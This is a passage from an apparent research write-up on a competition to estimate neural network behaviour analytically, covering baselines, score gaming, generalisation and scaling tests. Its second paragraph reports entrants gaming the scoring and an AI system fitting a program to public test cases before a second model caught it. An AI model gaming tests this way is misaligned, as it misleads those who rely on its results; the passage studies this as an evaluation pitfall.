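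Baselines also improve. At the Phase 1 size, an analytic method twice as good as plain sampling would have looked like a success in June, but in July it would have lost to fixed points by a factor of two. Similarly, suppose a model built for analysis needs 10 times as much computation as an ordinary one for the same ability. If its developers double its efficiency in a year while ordinary training becomes three times as efficient, it will then need 15 times as much.

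Competitors also optimise whatever the score measures. The score counted only the last layer, so skye_nygaard's program returns zeros for nearly all the other layers, and it returns only zeros for networks of any other size. Another Phase 1 entrant found and reported an operation whose additions the counter missed, which roughly doubled the budget. AI systems make such problems more pressing because they can try many variations with little effort. In one entrant's project, GPT 5.5 fitted a program to the public test cases, and a second language model caught it.

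Results for small or simple networks may not carry over to others. 504aldo rebuilt a formula that Team Puffi had fitted for Phase 1. On the Phase 2 networks, the rebuilt formula's error was about 45 times that of 504aldo's own estimator, even though the random networks in the two phases differed only in width and depth. Trained networks differ much more from random ones, and ARC still has no estimate that matches sampling for its 432-parameter trained network.

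Testing a method at several sizes gives better evidence than a single result, because it shows whether the method's disadvantage grows with size. Guide Labs tested its models with readable concepts this way and found that the disadvantage stayed roughly constant over a thousandfold range of computation. Cumulant propagation has passed such a test for width but not for depth.
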